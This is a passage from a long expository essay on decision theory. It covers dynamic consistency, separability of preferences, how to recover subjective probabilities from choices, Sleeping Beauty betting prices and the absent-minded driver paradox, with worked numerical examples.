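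Economists call this requirement dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff define it as an agent's updated preferences agreeing with the choices she made in advance for each contingency, and they call it the main justification for Bayesian updating. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, showed that a dynamically consistent agent must update by Bayes' rule if her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms other than the sure-thing principle. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived both expected utility and Bayesian updating from one set of axioms.

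These theorems support Dai's reply in ordinary cases, where the walker's bet on "rain" pays the same whatever she would have done on "dry". They do not help the program in the game that rewards differing responses. There, whether A or B is better on o₁ depends on what the program would do on o₂, and no probability it assigns after seeing o₁ contains that information.

### Branches that did not happen

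Dynamic consistency also poses a problem for people who reject Independence because of their attitude to risk. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) illustrates this with a version of Allais's lottery adapted from the economist Mark Machina. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets. If it is among tickets 90 to 100, the agent can have $1 million for certain, or she can gamble for $5 million, which she wins on tickets 90 to 99 and loses on ticket 100. Tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million in one problem and nothing in the other. When they choose before the draw, many people take the sure million in the first problem and gamble in the second.

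Suppose instead that the agent chooses only after learning that the ticket is among 90 to 100. She now faces the same options in both problems, a certain $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she takes the certain million in both, she abandons the plan she preferred in the problem where the other tickets paid nothing. In that problem, she would have paid at the start to bind herself to gamble, although she could have gambled for free. The economist Peter Hammond argued that a rational agent should choose as she would have planned and, at each stage, take the best prospect still open to her. With some technical assumptions, these two requirements imply that she maximizes expected utility, and therefore that her preferences are separable.

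Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended agents who don't treat the two situations alike. He wrote that, for such an agent, a risk she ran that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. An agent who ran an 89% risk of getting nothing has a different history from one who had an 89% chance of a million, so the first may still prefer to gamble after learning that the ticket is among 90 to 100. Her preferences are not separable, but she carries out her plan and has no reason to pay for a way to bind herself.

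The example of a mother who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets the car makes this position easier to accept. Suppose her daughter wins the toss. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would again prefer tossing a coin to handing over the car, and she would never stop tossing. But her son has already had his chance, and it seems reasonable for her to take that into account.

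In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito describes resolute choice, a similar solution by the philosopher Edward McClennen. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it later, even if she would by then prefer to do something else. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility with arguments about agents who can be led into a sure loss, and devotes a chapter to the case against resolute choice. Critics say that a resolute agent must either act against her current preferences or change them, and that changing them is no defence of the preferences she started with. This objection is serious for McClennen's agent but less serious for Machina's, whose preferences took the risk into account all along.

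Another reply is to question whether an agent's choices need to add up to the best plan. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, an agent controls only what she does at the present choice point, so what would happen if she chose differently at other points is irrelevant to what she should do now. This is plausible for someone holding a lottery ticket, but harder to apply to a program that runs on the same input in several places, because whether the program controls only one of those runs is part of the dispute.

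*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* raises a problem for Machina's defence. The defence treats the agent's attitude to a whole gamble, including the parts that are over, as one of her ends, which nobody can criticise on instrumental grounds. But then nobody could criticise someone who craves certainty, even though she might choose a safe option that pays less than a risky one whatever happens. If only attitudes to outcomes count as ends, that choice is clearly a mistake. The paper argues that even by this standard, an agent whose preferences are not separable can avoid the sure loss without making them separable.

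Its conclusion that the argument from sure loss does not prove separability seems right. An agent must have separable preferences if she both follows her plans and ignores branches that did not happen, but it takes a further argument to show that she must do both. Galanis (2019) notes in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that agents who are sensitive to ambiguity (unknown probabilities) also have to give up one of the two. An expected-utility maximiser who updates by Bayes' rule can keep both.

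### Independence as an approximation

Nesov accepted that alternatives in different possible worlds can normally be modeled side by side, like two physical systems that do not interact. But he wrote that Independence "isn't really true, it's approximation", and he expected it to fail as agents became able to study what would have happened in other worlds. Ordinary physics can carry information between two copies, but he thought that carrying it between two possible worlds takes a mind that can work out what happens in the other one. His example was short computer programs, since another program can prove what they would do and act on the result.

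A change to the umbrella example illustrates how good the approximation can be. Suppose a neighbour who knows the walker's strategy gives her a bonus of ε if it prescribes the same action on both forecasts. The values on the diagonal of the table rise by ε, so V is no longer separable. The best strategy that doesn't earn the bonus is worth 6.5, and the best one that does is "always take the umbrella", worth 5.0 + ε. If ε is below 1.5, the walker can ignore the bonus and still choose the best strategy. If ε is 2, ignoring the bonus leads her to choose a strategy worth 0.5 less than the best one.

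The program that gains only when its responses differ has no such margin. The separable table closest to its payoffs by least squares has 2/3 in every entry. Under that table, all nine strategies are equally good, although six actually have a payoff of 1 and three have a payoff of 0.

One reader objected that if possible future states seem to interact, the modeller has represented them wrongly. Nesov's own proposal is partly in line with this objection. He suggested comparing whole strategies, treating each action as a component of one global decision. Expected utility can handle the program's game in that form, since every strategy has a definite payoff, but individual observations still have no separate values. Nesov did not know what should replace those values. He thought he might find preferences that no prior and utility could represent, or a way of "lifting" the probabilities of observations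 to strategies.

In 2013, a contributor to LessWrong extended the claim from Independence to Bayesian probability as a whole. The contributor tentatively argued that Bayesian probability only approximates what we want, though many people think of it as the exact theory of uncertainty that other methods approximate. On this view, it is the only correct theory for an idealised kind of uncertainty, but real uncertainty is either indexical or logical. Logical uncertainty is about what follows from information one already has, such as the trillionth digit of pi. The usual justification of probability requires an agent to agree fully with logic, which an agent with limited computing power cannot do. The contributor later conceded that this division assumes every mathematically possible world exists, and that doubt about the assumption would be a third kind of uncertainty.

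The indexical half of the argument does not depend on predictors or proofs. An agent may later return to exactly her current state of mind, and the chance that she does may depend slightly on what she does now. Her probabilities of being at one time or another then depend on the decision they were supposed to guide, though for most people the effect must be tiny.

The discussion also produced a game in which the effect is large. On each of ten days, a player chooses between a red and a blue envelope, one of which contains $1,000. She takes a pill every morning that makes her forget the previous days. On the first day the money is in the red envelope with probability 0.6, and on every later day it is in whichever envelope she did not pick on the first. If she always picks red, she expects $600 in total. If she picks red with probability q each day, she expects

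0.4 + 0.2q + 18q(1 − q) thousand dollars,

where 2q(1 − q) is the chance that her pick on a given later day differs from her first. The best value of q is 91/180, just over a half, and it is worth about $5,000.

For a player who considers each of the ten days equally likely, the probability that today's money is in the red envelope is 0.06 if she always picks red and 0.96 if she always picks blue. As in the two-button game, she needs a strategy before she can calculate this probability.

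One commenter replied that updateless decision theory avoids the problem because it does not use indexicals. The contributor was not fully convinced, because an updateless agent still maximises a weighted sum and has to choose the weights before it decides, so a similar problem might arise for the weights. Readers also recommended Savage's method of deriving probabilities from preferences, but that method assumes that states do not depend on the agent's acts, and in the envelope game they do. The contributor suggested that the difficulty with priors might disappear if the weights measured how much the agent cares about each world rather than how probable it thinks that world is.

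## How far preferences over strategies determine probabilities

Even when an agent's values are separable, they determine only the product of probability and utility at each observation, not the two factors separately. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 does not settle the factors, because an agent can always lower one probability, raise another and adjust the utilities to match.

### One agent, two descriptions

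Suppose a lamp will light up red or green, and an agent must then press a button or wait. On red, pressing pays $10 and waiting pays $5. On green, pressing pays $2 and waiting pays $5. One observer thinks the agent gives red a probability of 0.3 and values a dollar at one unit of utility on either colour. Another thinks the agent considers the colours equally likely but values a dollar at 0.6 units on red and 1.4 on green.

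| | Probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 | Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on red | 0.3 × 10 | 0.5 × 6 | 3.0 |
| Wait on red | 0.3 × 5 | 0.5 × 3 | 1.5 |
| Press on green | 0.7 × 2 | 0.5 × 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Wait on green | 0.7 × 5 | 0.5 × 7 | 3.5 |

Under both descriptions, pressing only on red is worth 6.5, always waiting 5.0, always pressing 4.4, and pressing only on green 2.9. Lotteries over these strategies also have the same values under both, so the observers could offer her any number of such lotteries without finding out which description is right.

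The same can be done with any positive probabilities p′(o) that add up to 1, because the utilities u′(o, a) = p(o)u(o, a)/p′(o) leave every product p(o)u(o, a) unchanged. Her preferences do show that she gives an observation positive probability if she cares what she does after making it. If she doesn't care, she may think the observation impossible, or she may be indifferent to what happens after it.

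Economists call a utility state-dependent if the value of a prize varies with the state of the world, here the colour of the lamp. Such utilities are common. Someone who buys an expensive insurance policy that pays $1,000 if she falls ill may expect to fall ill, or may expect to need money more if she does.

### Savage's remedy

Savage's theory rules out the second description by making utility depend only on the consequence, so that $5 is worth the same on red as on green. An observer can then compare the same prize on different colours. Adding $5 to a bet's payout on red raises the bet's value to the agent by 1.5, and adding it on green raises the value by 3.5. The ratio is 3 to 7, so red must have probability 0.3.

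Savage's axioms do not establish that utility is constant in this way. P3 constrains only how the agent ranks consequences. She prefers more money to less on either colour, so she satisfies P3 whichever observer is right. The theorem yields a unique probability because it is restricted to representations with a constant utility, and critics regard that restriction as a convention.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pressed this criticism in 1990 with an example about dollars and yen, which can be adapted to the lamp. Suppose a dollar buys 90 yen if the lamp is red and 210 yen if it is green. The agent values a dollar on red at 0.3 and a dollar on green at 0.7, so she values a yen at 0.3/90 on red and 0.7/210 on green, which are both 1/300. Two observers can follow Savage's method from these same preferences and reach different probabilities. One assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether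 the lamp is red or green, and concludes that red has probability 0.3. The other assumes this about a yen, and concludes that red has probability 0.5.

The convention does no harm if the observers only want to predict which strategy she will choose, because they both predict the same one, but it matters if they want to know what she believes.

The axioms in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) use both the agent's actual preferences and those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require the two to be consistent. For example, suppose the values she places on an extra dollar on red and one on green are in the ratio 3 to 7. If she would value them equally were red and green each to have probability 1/2, then a dollar has the same utility on both, and her actual probability for red is 0.3.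 If the ratio would still be 3 to 7, the difference comes from her utilities, and her actual probability for red is 0.5.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 system does not guarantee a unique result, because it starts from an arbitrary auxiliary probability. An agent's preferences under one hypothetical distribution might imply utilities that don't fit her preferences under another. The same paper elaborates a system by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that does guarantee uniqueness. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that system with a second preference relation, over lotteries whose outcomes are pairs of a state and a prize, such as "a 60% chance of red with $5 and a 40% chance of green with $2". If both relations satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree within each state, together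 they determine the utilities and the probability, at least for states in which the agent cares which prize she gets.

These results show that enough preferences can identify probabilities. But nobody can offer a walker a 60% chance of rain, so she has to report what she would prefer if someone could. Anyone who trusts that report might just as well ask her how likely she thinks rain is.

### Acts that change the odds

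The economist Jacques Drèze suggested using acts that change how likely the states are, a source of evidence closer to actual choice. Karni later developed a theory with action-dependent probabilities, cited in *Subjective Probabilities on a State Space* as Karni (2011).

Suppose the agent can pull a lever that makes red more likely, and that an observer can elicit her preferences among combinations of the lever and bets on the lamp. If she leaves the lever alone, an extra dollar is worth 0.3 to her on red and 0.7 on green, as before. If she pulls it, the observer finds that the figures are 0.45 and 0.35. These cannot be probabilities, because they add up to 0.8, so a dollar can't be worth one unit on both colours. Let k be the value of a dollar on red and m its value on green. Dividing each figure by the value of a dollar gives a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1 in both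 cases:

0.3/k + 0.7/m = 1 and 0.45/k + 0.35/m = 1.

The only solution is k = 0.6 and m = 1.4. The agent therefore gives red a probability of 0.5 if she leaves the lever alone and 0.75 if she pulls it, so the second observer was right. If the figures with the lever had been 0.6 and 0.4, the solution would have been k = m = 1, and the first observer would have been right.

The method works only for states that the agent thinks she can influence, which excludes most weather. It also assumes that pulling the lever changes the odds without changing what a dollar is worth to her on either colour. If the lever is heavy and she would spend the money on a massage, a dollar is worth more to her after she pulls it, and the equations no longer hold. Finally, the method drops Savage's assumption that states do not depend on acts, so it gives a probability of red for each position of the lever rather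 than a single probability like the one in the umbrella example. Separate probabilities may be the right kind of answer for an agent whose strategy affects what she will observe.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Savage's remedy needs a prize that can be the same in two states. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, using mathematics by Ethan Bolker, developed a decision theory that does not separate states from consequences. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* explains that Savage attaches probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, whereas Jeffrey assigns both probability and desirability over the same possible worlds. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is an event like any other, and the agent compares events by how much she would welcome the news that they occur.

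Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives the central formula. If A and B are incompatible, then

Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B).

The desirability of "A or B" must therefore lie between those of A and B. In *The Logic of Decision*, notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) asks which preference relations average in this way. According to Samet and Schmeidler (2019), Bolker's axioms guarantee that a ratio of two measures can represent the agent's preferences. A measure assigns a number to each event, and the number for "A or B" is the sum of the numbers for A and B when the two are incompatible. One measure is the probability P, and the other is Q(E) = P(E)V(E), where V(E) is the expected utility given E, so Q/P = V.

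Many other pairs of measures give the same ranking. Take

P′ = aP + bQ and Q′ = cP + dQ,

where ad − bc is positive and P′ is positive for every event that P considers possible. The new expected utility is V′ = (c + dV)/(a + bV), which rises whenever V rises, so no preference changes. If b is zero, this only changes the scale and the zero point of utility. If b is not zero, part of what counted as utility moves into the probabilities. Once we fix the total probability at 1 and choose a scale and a zero for utility, one free number remains. This is much less freedom than in the lamp example, where any positive probabilities would do.

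Abram Demski's post *probability is real and value is complex* presents the transformation geometrically, with each event drawn as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is P and whose vertical coordinate is Q. The agent prefers events whose arrows have a greater slope. Turning all the arrows by the same angle preserves the order of the slopes as long as every arrow still points to the right. Demski credits Scott Garrabrant with the idea of drawing events as arrows, and Vladimir Nesov with noticing in 2009 that one can mix probability with utility in different ways.

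In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between a left path and a right path without knowing which of two equally probable worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. She also considers it equally likely that she will take either path. Turning the arrows by 30 degrees gives the following figures, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to 1:

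| World and path | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The left path was worth 0.25 and the right path −0.25. They are now worth about 0.97 and 0.29, so she still goes left. (The gap between the paths in Right World is now about 1.45; the post gives 0.9.) But her probability of being in Left World has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.25 given that she goes left, and risen to about 0.69 given that she goes right.

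One commenter asked how the traveller's choice of path could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world. Demski agreed that this was strange but insisted that it follows from the axioms. Another commenter pointed out that if she believes the two worlds are equally likely whichever path she takes, that belief already constrains her probabilities. This seems to be the best answer to the example. World and path are no longer independent after the rotation, so a traveller who knows that they are independent can reject the rotated description. But she rejects it because of a belief that no preference among these events reveals. Joyce (1999) includes such beliefs in a theorem of Bolker's type that takes both probability under a supposition and preference under a supposition as primitive.

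The freedom also depends on limits to how good or bad events can be. A turn of 45 degrees would give the golden city probability zero, and a larger turn would make its probability negative. If some events were arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, any turn would make some probability negative, and only the ordinary changes of scale would remain.

Demski did not think that people should model agents as sets of arrows. He later wrote that much of the post's point was that an agent can have an expected value for every event without having a utility function from which those values are calculated. Comparing two events is fairly easy, while comparing two complete descriptions of a world is nearly impossible. One reader preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived probability from conditions on coherent belief and only then introduced utility. The rotation is harmless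 on that approach because the probabilities are not derived from preferences.

### Dai on beliefs and values

In his October 2009 post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai used Nesov's observation to ask why people have separate beliefs and values. The first part of his question is why human preferences have roughly the structure of expected utility, which requires Independence. The second is why, given that structure, people represent it as a probability and a utility when two probability functions would be enough.

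Dai thought the answers mattered because people tend to regard beliefs, but not values, as right or wrong. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what humanity would want, in part by replacing people's wrong beliefs while treating their values with much more respect. If the line between beliefs and values is arbitrary, so is the choice of which to correct. One commenter replied that how preferences are divided into beliefs and values is only a matter of interpretation, since behaviour stays the same. Dai answered that this would then be an argument against such proposals.

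Dai did not accept that agents who violate Independence must lose money. He thought such losses generally require circular preferences, and preferences can violate Independence without being circular. Another suggestion was that people satisfy the axiom because they know too little to care about most interactions. Dai objected that a pseudorandom generator could produce preferences that also contain little information but show hardly any independence. He left that puzzle open and set indexical uncertainty aside.

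He offered two tentative explanations for the choice of representation. An agent with one probability function and one utility function does half as much updating as an agent with two probability functions. Evolution may also have favoured people who share a prior and differ only in their utilities, because they can tell each other their conclusions without passing on all the evidence. These explanations give reasons why a particular split between probability and utility would be useful, but they don't imply that a person's preferences determine that split.

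Dai's post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, also from 2009, considers four interpretations of the weights on possible worlds. If only one world is real, the weights could be beliefs about which one it is. If all possible worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about it. Dai's main objection to all four is that the weights are arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but every way to specify one brings in some information. For instance, one could weight each world by the probability that a universal computer fed random input would output it, but the weights would depend on the choice of computer.

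Dai leaned towards treating the weights as measures of how much a person cares about each world, because nobody expects values to be free of arbitrariness and because this view suits an updateless agent, which never revises its weights. A commenter objected that people could then adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything goes their way. Dai replied that people don't care only about those worlds, and that they cannot choose their weights at will, just as they cannot decide to give everything infinite utility. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets. If not, the commenter presumably already cared more about simple, lawful worlds.

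The reply answers the charge that anything goes, but it implies that a gambler who puts everything into lottery tickets because he cares mostly about worlds in which he wins has made no factual mistake. Most people would say that he has. The commenter himself rejected wishful thinking because he had tried it when he was younger and it had failed. Caring also blurs the distinction it was meant to explain, because "I care half as much about this world" and "everything in this world is worth half as much to me" lead to the same choices. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a later post that builds on Dai among others, considers several definitions of probability and concludes that none of them really works.

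### What Beauty pays for a ticket

When an agent can be copied, the product also includes the number of times the agent acts. In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an updateless theory for such cases, agents use the prior probabilities of worlds, their utility functions and the fact that identical copies make the same decisions. They do not assign a probability to being at a particular waking.

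Suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she may pay x for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys, she loses x once after heads, and after tails she gains 1 − x twice. If she values the total over wakings, buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive for any price below 2/3. If she values the average over wakings, the two gains after tails count as one, and buying is worth

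1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

so she pays at most 1/2. These prices are the probabilities of tails that thirding and halfing would give her. On Sunday she would want her later selves to buy below the relevant price and refuse above it, and Armstrong assumes that she can commit them to do so.

A selfish agent may pay up to 2/3 or only up to 1/2, depending on whom she counts as herself. In the variant where a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, let the possible people be Beauty and Snow White. After heads, each is equally likely to be the one who exists. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she neither gains nor loses when Snow White exists alone. Buying at price x is then worth 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4, so she pays up to 2/3. If she identifies with anyone psychologically just like her, she also counts Snow White's loss after heads as her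 own. Buying is then worth 1/2 − x, so she pays up to 1/2.

These prices don't seem to show that the probability of tails depends on Beauty's values. Suppose a bookmaker sells someone a ticket on tails for an ordinary coin toss and, if the coin lands tails, makes her buy a second one at the same price. She will pay up to 2/3 for each ticket, by the same calculation as Beauty. Nobody would infer that she thinks tails has probability 2/3, because the price is explained by her larger stake after tails.

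Armstrong's treatment of averages gives another reason to doubt that the price measures belief. Suppose Beauty averages over everyone she cares about, including n people who have no part in the experiment. After tails the average gain is 2(1 − x)/(2 + n), and after heads the average loss is x/(1 + n). The highest price x she will pay is therefore (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n), which is 0.50 if n is zero, about 0.65 if n is ten, and close to 2/3 if n is very large. Armstrong compares this to the way the self-sampling assumption gives different probabilities for different reference classes. But the existence of ten bystanders isn't evidence about the coin, so it would be odd to say that caring about them makes Beauty more confident of tails.

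Armstrong thinks that the strongest arguments for having subjective probabilities at all no longer apply here, so the problem is more than a gap between betting odds and belief. Philosophers have argued for thirding by showing that halfers can be led into a sure loss. Armstrong replies that these arguments depend on an assumption about how much the agent at each waking values money won or lost at the others, so they do not favour thirding in general.

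A change to the bet supports part of this. With the ordinary coin, removing the second ticket lowers the buyer's price to 1/2. For Beauty, suppose the experimenters cancel one of her two tickets at random after tails and refund its price. A thirder who considers only the ticket in her hand values it at 2/3 × 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x, so she pays up to 1/2. A halfer who counts what both wakings buy values the purchase at 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so she also pays up to 1/2. In the original bet, both pay up to 2/3. Changing the stakes moves their prices together, so it does not distinguish between the two credences.

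It doesn't follow that she has no credence, or that her values determine it, unless a probability is nothing more than its role in choice. Someone who accepts Elga's argument for 1/3, which doesn't involve bets, has no reason to grant that premise. Armstrong's calculations don't make all probability depend on values either, since each starts with a prior of 1/2 for the coin.

The price Beauty would pay for a ticket on tails at a waking doesn't determine even that prior. She would pay up to 2/3 if she thinks the coin is fair and values the total, but also if she gives tails a prior of 2/3 and values the average. A ticket sold only once, on Sunday, would distinguish the two cases, because she would pay up to 1/2 in the first and up to 2/3 in the second. This assumes, as Savage does, that money is worth as much to her after heads as after tails.

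## Recovering probabilities when one program acts in several places

When Sleeping Beauty buys a ticket at one waking, her purchase doesn't change what a ticket is worth at the other. In many problems with copies, though, the value of an act in one place depends on what the agent does elsewhere. The absent-minded driver's choice at one junction, for example, determines whether he reaches the next, so the value of his strategy isn't a sum with one term for each junction. But if he considers only a small change to a strategy he already has, he can add up the effects junction by junction, with weights proportional to the credences that thirding gives.

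### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

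Game theorists say that a player who forgets something he once knew has imperfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein coined "absent-mindedness" for the special case in which he cannot tell apart two points on the same path through the game. A program that runs twice on the same input is in the same position as their absent-minded driver, because it cannot tell the two runs apart.

If the driver can't randomise, he should always continue, which is worth 1, because he would otherwise leave at the first exit and get 0. A random device helps him. Suppose he continues with probability p and draws afresh at each junction. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p², so his strategy is worth

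V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore the ex ante optimal strategy, the one he would choose in the bar. Its expected value is 4/3.

Now suppose that he is following this plan and arrives at a junction. Thirding gives each situation the credence

expected visits to that situation / expected visits to all situations with the same observation.

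He always visits the first junction, and he visits the second with probability 2/3. His credence that he is at the first is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein justify the formula by long-run frequency. Over many such drives, three fifths of his junction visits would be to the first.

The apparent paradox arises when he uses this credence to review his plan. Let him hold 3/5 fixed and choose a new probability q of continuing, both here and at any later junction. He then expects

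3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q).

The first term covers the case in which he is at the first junction, with the whole drive ahead of him, and the second covers the case in which he is at the second junction, where continuing yields 1 and exiting yields 4. The total peaks at 9/5 when q = 1/3, compared with 8/5 if he keeps to q = 2/3. He now wants to exit twice as often as he planned, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would reach a junction. If he acted on this reasoning at every junction, he would average V(1/3) = 1, which is less than the 4/3 he gets by following his plan.

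The conflict also arises without random devices. Suppose a driver who plans always to continue reaches a junction and thinks it equally likely to be either one. Exiting then seems to be worth 2 and continuing 1. But if he infers from this that he would have exited at the first junction, he must be at the first junction now, so he ought to continue.

If the driver can randomize, this circular reasoning has a consistent solution. A driver who expects to continue with probability p gives the first junction a credence of 1/(1 + p), and then prefers to continue with probability (4 − 3p)/6. The two probabilities are equal only at p = 4/9, so he exits with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this strategy time consistent, but its expected payoff is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

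### Changing one act at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at a junction, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that he can determine his action only at the junction where he is, and that he knows he reasons the same way at the other junction.

On this view, he should assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction and consider changing only his present act. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first junction, he reaches the second, where he expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Since the two acts are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

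A strategy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in deviating at a single point. Aumann, Hart and Perry call such a strategy "action-optimal". Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper contains the same calculation, which they say owes much to discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. However, they did not accept it as the only correct analysis. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask what "mysterious psychic process" could convince a driver that changing his mind now is a single event, when he will face identical circumstances later.

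The question is fair, but it does not justify the calculation that led to q = 1/3. That calculation applies the driver's new choice to the later junction but not to the earlier one, because the credence of 3/5 assumes that he continued with probability 2/3 at the earlier junction. If his current choice is evidence of what he will do at a later, identical junction, it is equally good evidence of what he did at an earlier one.

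Other contributors to the debate reached the same strategy in different ways. Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents who each take the other's behaviour as given. Joseph Halpern assumed that any replanning happens at the first junction, so the driver again maximises 4q − 3q². Piccione and Rubinstein found neither assumption compelling and thought several ways of reasoning about the problem were defensible.

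They also proposed a test in which a program calculates the driver's strategy at each junction. He can type Y to carry it out, or N to replace the program for the rest of the trip with one that continues with some fixed probability. If the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the replacement continues with probability 1/3, typing N has an expected payoff of 9/5, against 8/5 for Y. The driver therefore seems to have a reason to replace a "rational" program.

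But the option of typing N changes the problem, because a replacement made at the first junction is still in force at the second and so works as a crude memory. Typing N with probability 1/4 at each junction is worth 1.375 in advance, which is more than 4/3, while always typing N is worth only 1. The driver in the bar would therefore also want to type N some of the time, so his plan doesn't conflict with his later judgment.

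### Where the weights come from

To see why thirding works here, imagine that the driver could continue with probability p₁ at the first junction and p₂ at the second. His strategy would be worth p₁(4 − 3p₂). This is a product that no sum of separate terms can reproduce, so V is not separable. Now start with p₁ = p₂ = p and raise both by a small amount ε. The value changes by approximately

ε × [1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3)].

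At the first junction, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting, and at the second, 3 less. The multipliers 1 and p are the expected numbers of visits to the two junctions. Dividing them by their total, 1 + p, gives the thirding credences. This division doesn't change the bracket's sign, so a driver who compares the two acts using these credences is checking whether V rises or falls as p increases. At p = 2/3 the bracket is 2 − 2 = 0.

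The same reasoning works in general. For a given strategy, let N(s) be the expected number of visits to situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of doing a on one visit to s and following the strategy everywhere else. If the agent moves a small probability ε from action a to action b on some observation, the value of the strategy changes by approximately

ε × Σ N(s)[Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the situations with that observation. The agent might make the changed choice more than once, but the chance of that is of order ε² and doesn't affect the slope. If the strategy is optimal, no such change can have a positive slope. Every action that the strategy uses must therefore do at least as well as any other when N(s) supplies the weights.

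This argument underlies Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 theorem that every ex ante optimal strategy is ratifiable under the frequency-based credences. They prove it by writing the value of a strategy as a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions and differentiating it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer restate the theorem in the language of decision theory in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). In their version, the ex ante optimal strategy is compatible with causal decision theory and thirding if all the dependence between choices comes from exact copies.

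Piccione and Rubinstein give another example, which shows how the theorem applies when there are two observations. An agent chooses L with probability a on the first observation, which she may meet twice, and with probability b on the second. Her strategy is worth a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b). The best strategy is always to choose L, which is worth 1. If she follows this strategy and, on making the first observation, gives equal credence to her two possible positions, switching to R for the rest of the game looks worth 1.5. But at a = b = 1 the value has a slope of 2 in a and 1 in b, so moving a little probability to R on either observation lowers it. Always choosing L is therefore ratifiable, even though she would reject it if she reviewed her whole plan.

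Jessica Taylor proved a similar result in 2016 for a model closer to computer programs. Her post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* describes an environment that moves from state to state while an agent with no memory acts only on its current observation. The expected number of steps is finite. UDT is updateless decision theory, CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption, or thirding. Taylor considers an agent that shifts a little probability from one action to another, and adds up the effects over all the states it visits.

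She leaves the weights N(s) as expected numbers of visits instead of dividing them by their total. This lets her include observations that never occur under the strategy, for which the division would be 0/0. It also shows that the proof needs only the ratios of the weights, which come from the model of the environment. The weights don't have to add up to 1 or measure anyone's confidence.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), whose setting Cooper and colleagues generalise, show that a strategy is ratifiable for a causal agent who uses thirding exactly when no small shift of probability between actions would raise the strategy's ex ante value to first order. A weaker form of separability therefore holds, because the slope of V at any given strategy is a sum of terms for separate situations, even though V itself is not.

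The theorem assumes that the agent can choose at random. If the driver must either always continue or always exit, the better plan is to continue, but a driver following that plan has credence 1/2 in being at each junction and would rather exit. Always exiting isn't ratifiable either, because he would then be sure that he was at the first junction and could get home by continuing once. The theorem also assumes that every decision point belongs to exactly one group of points that the agent can't tell apart. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops this assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test. The assumption holds for copies that receive identical input, since an observation is by definition the input they share.

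### Ratifiable strategies that are worse

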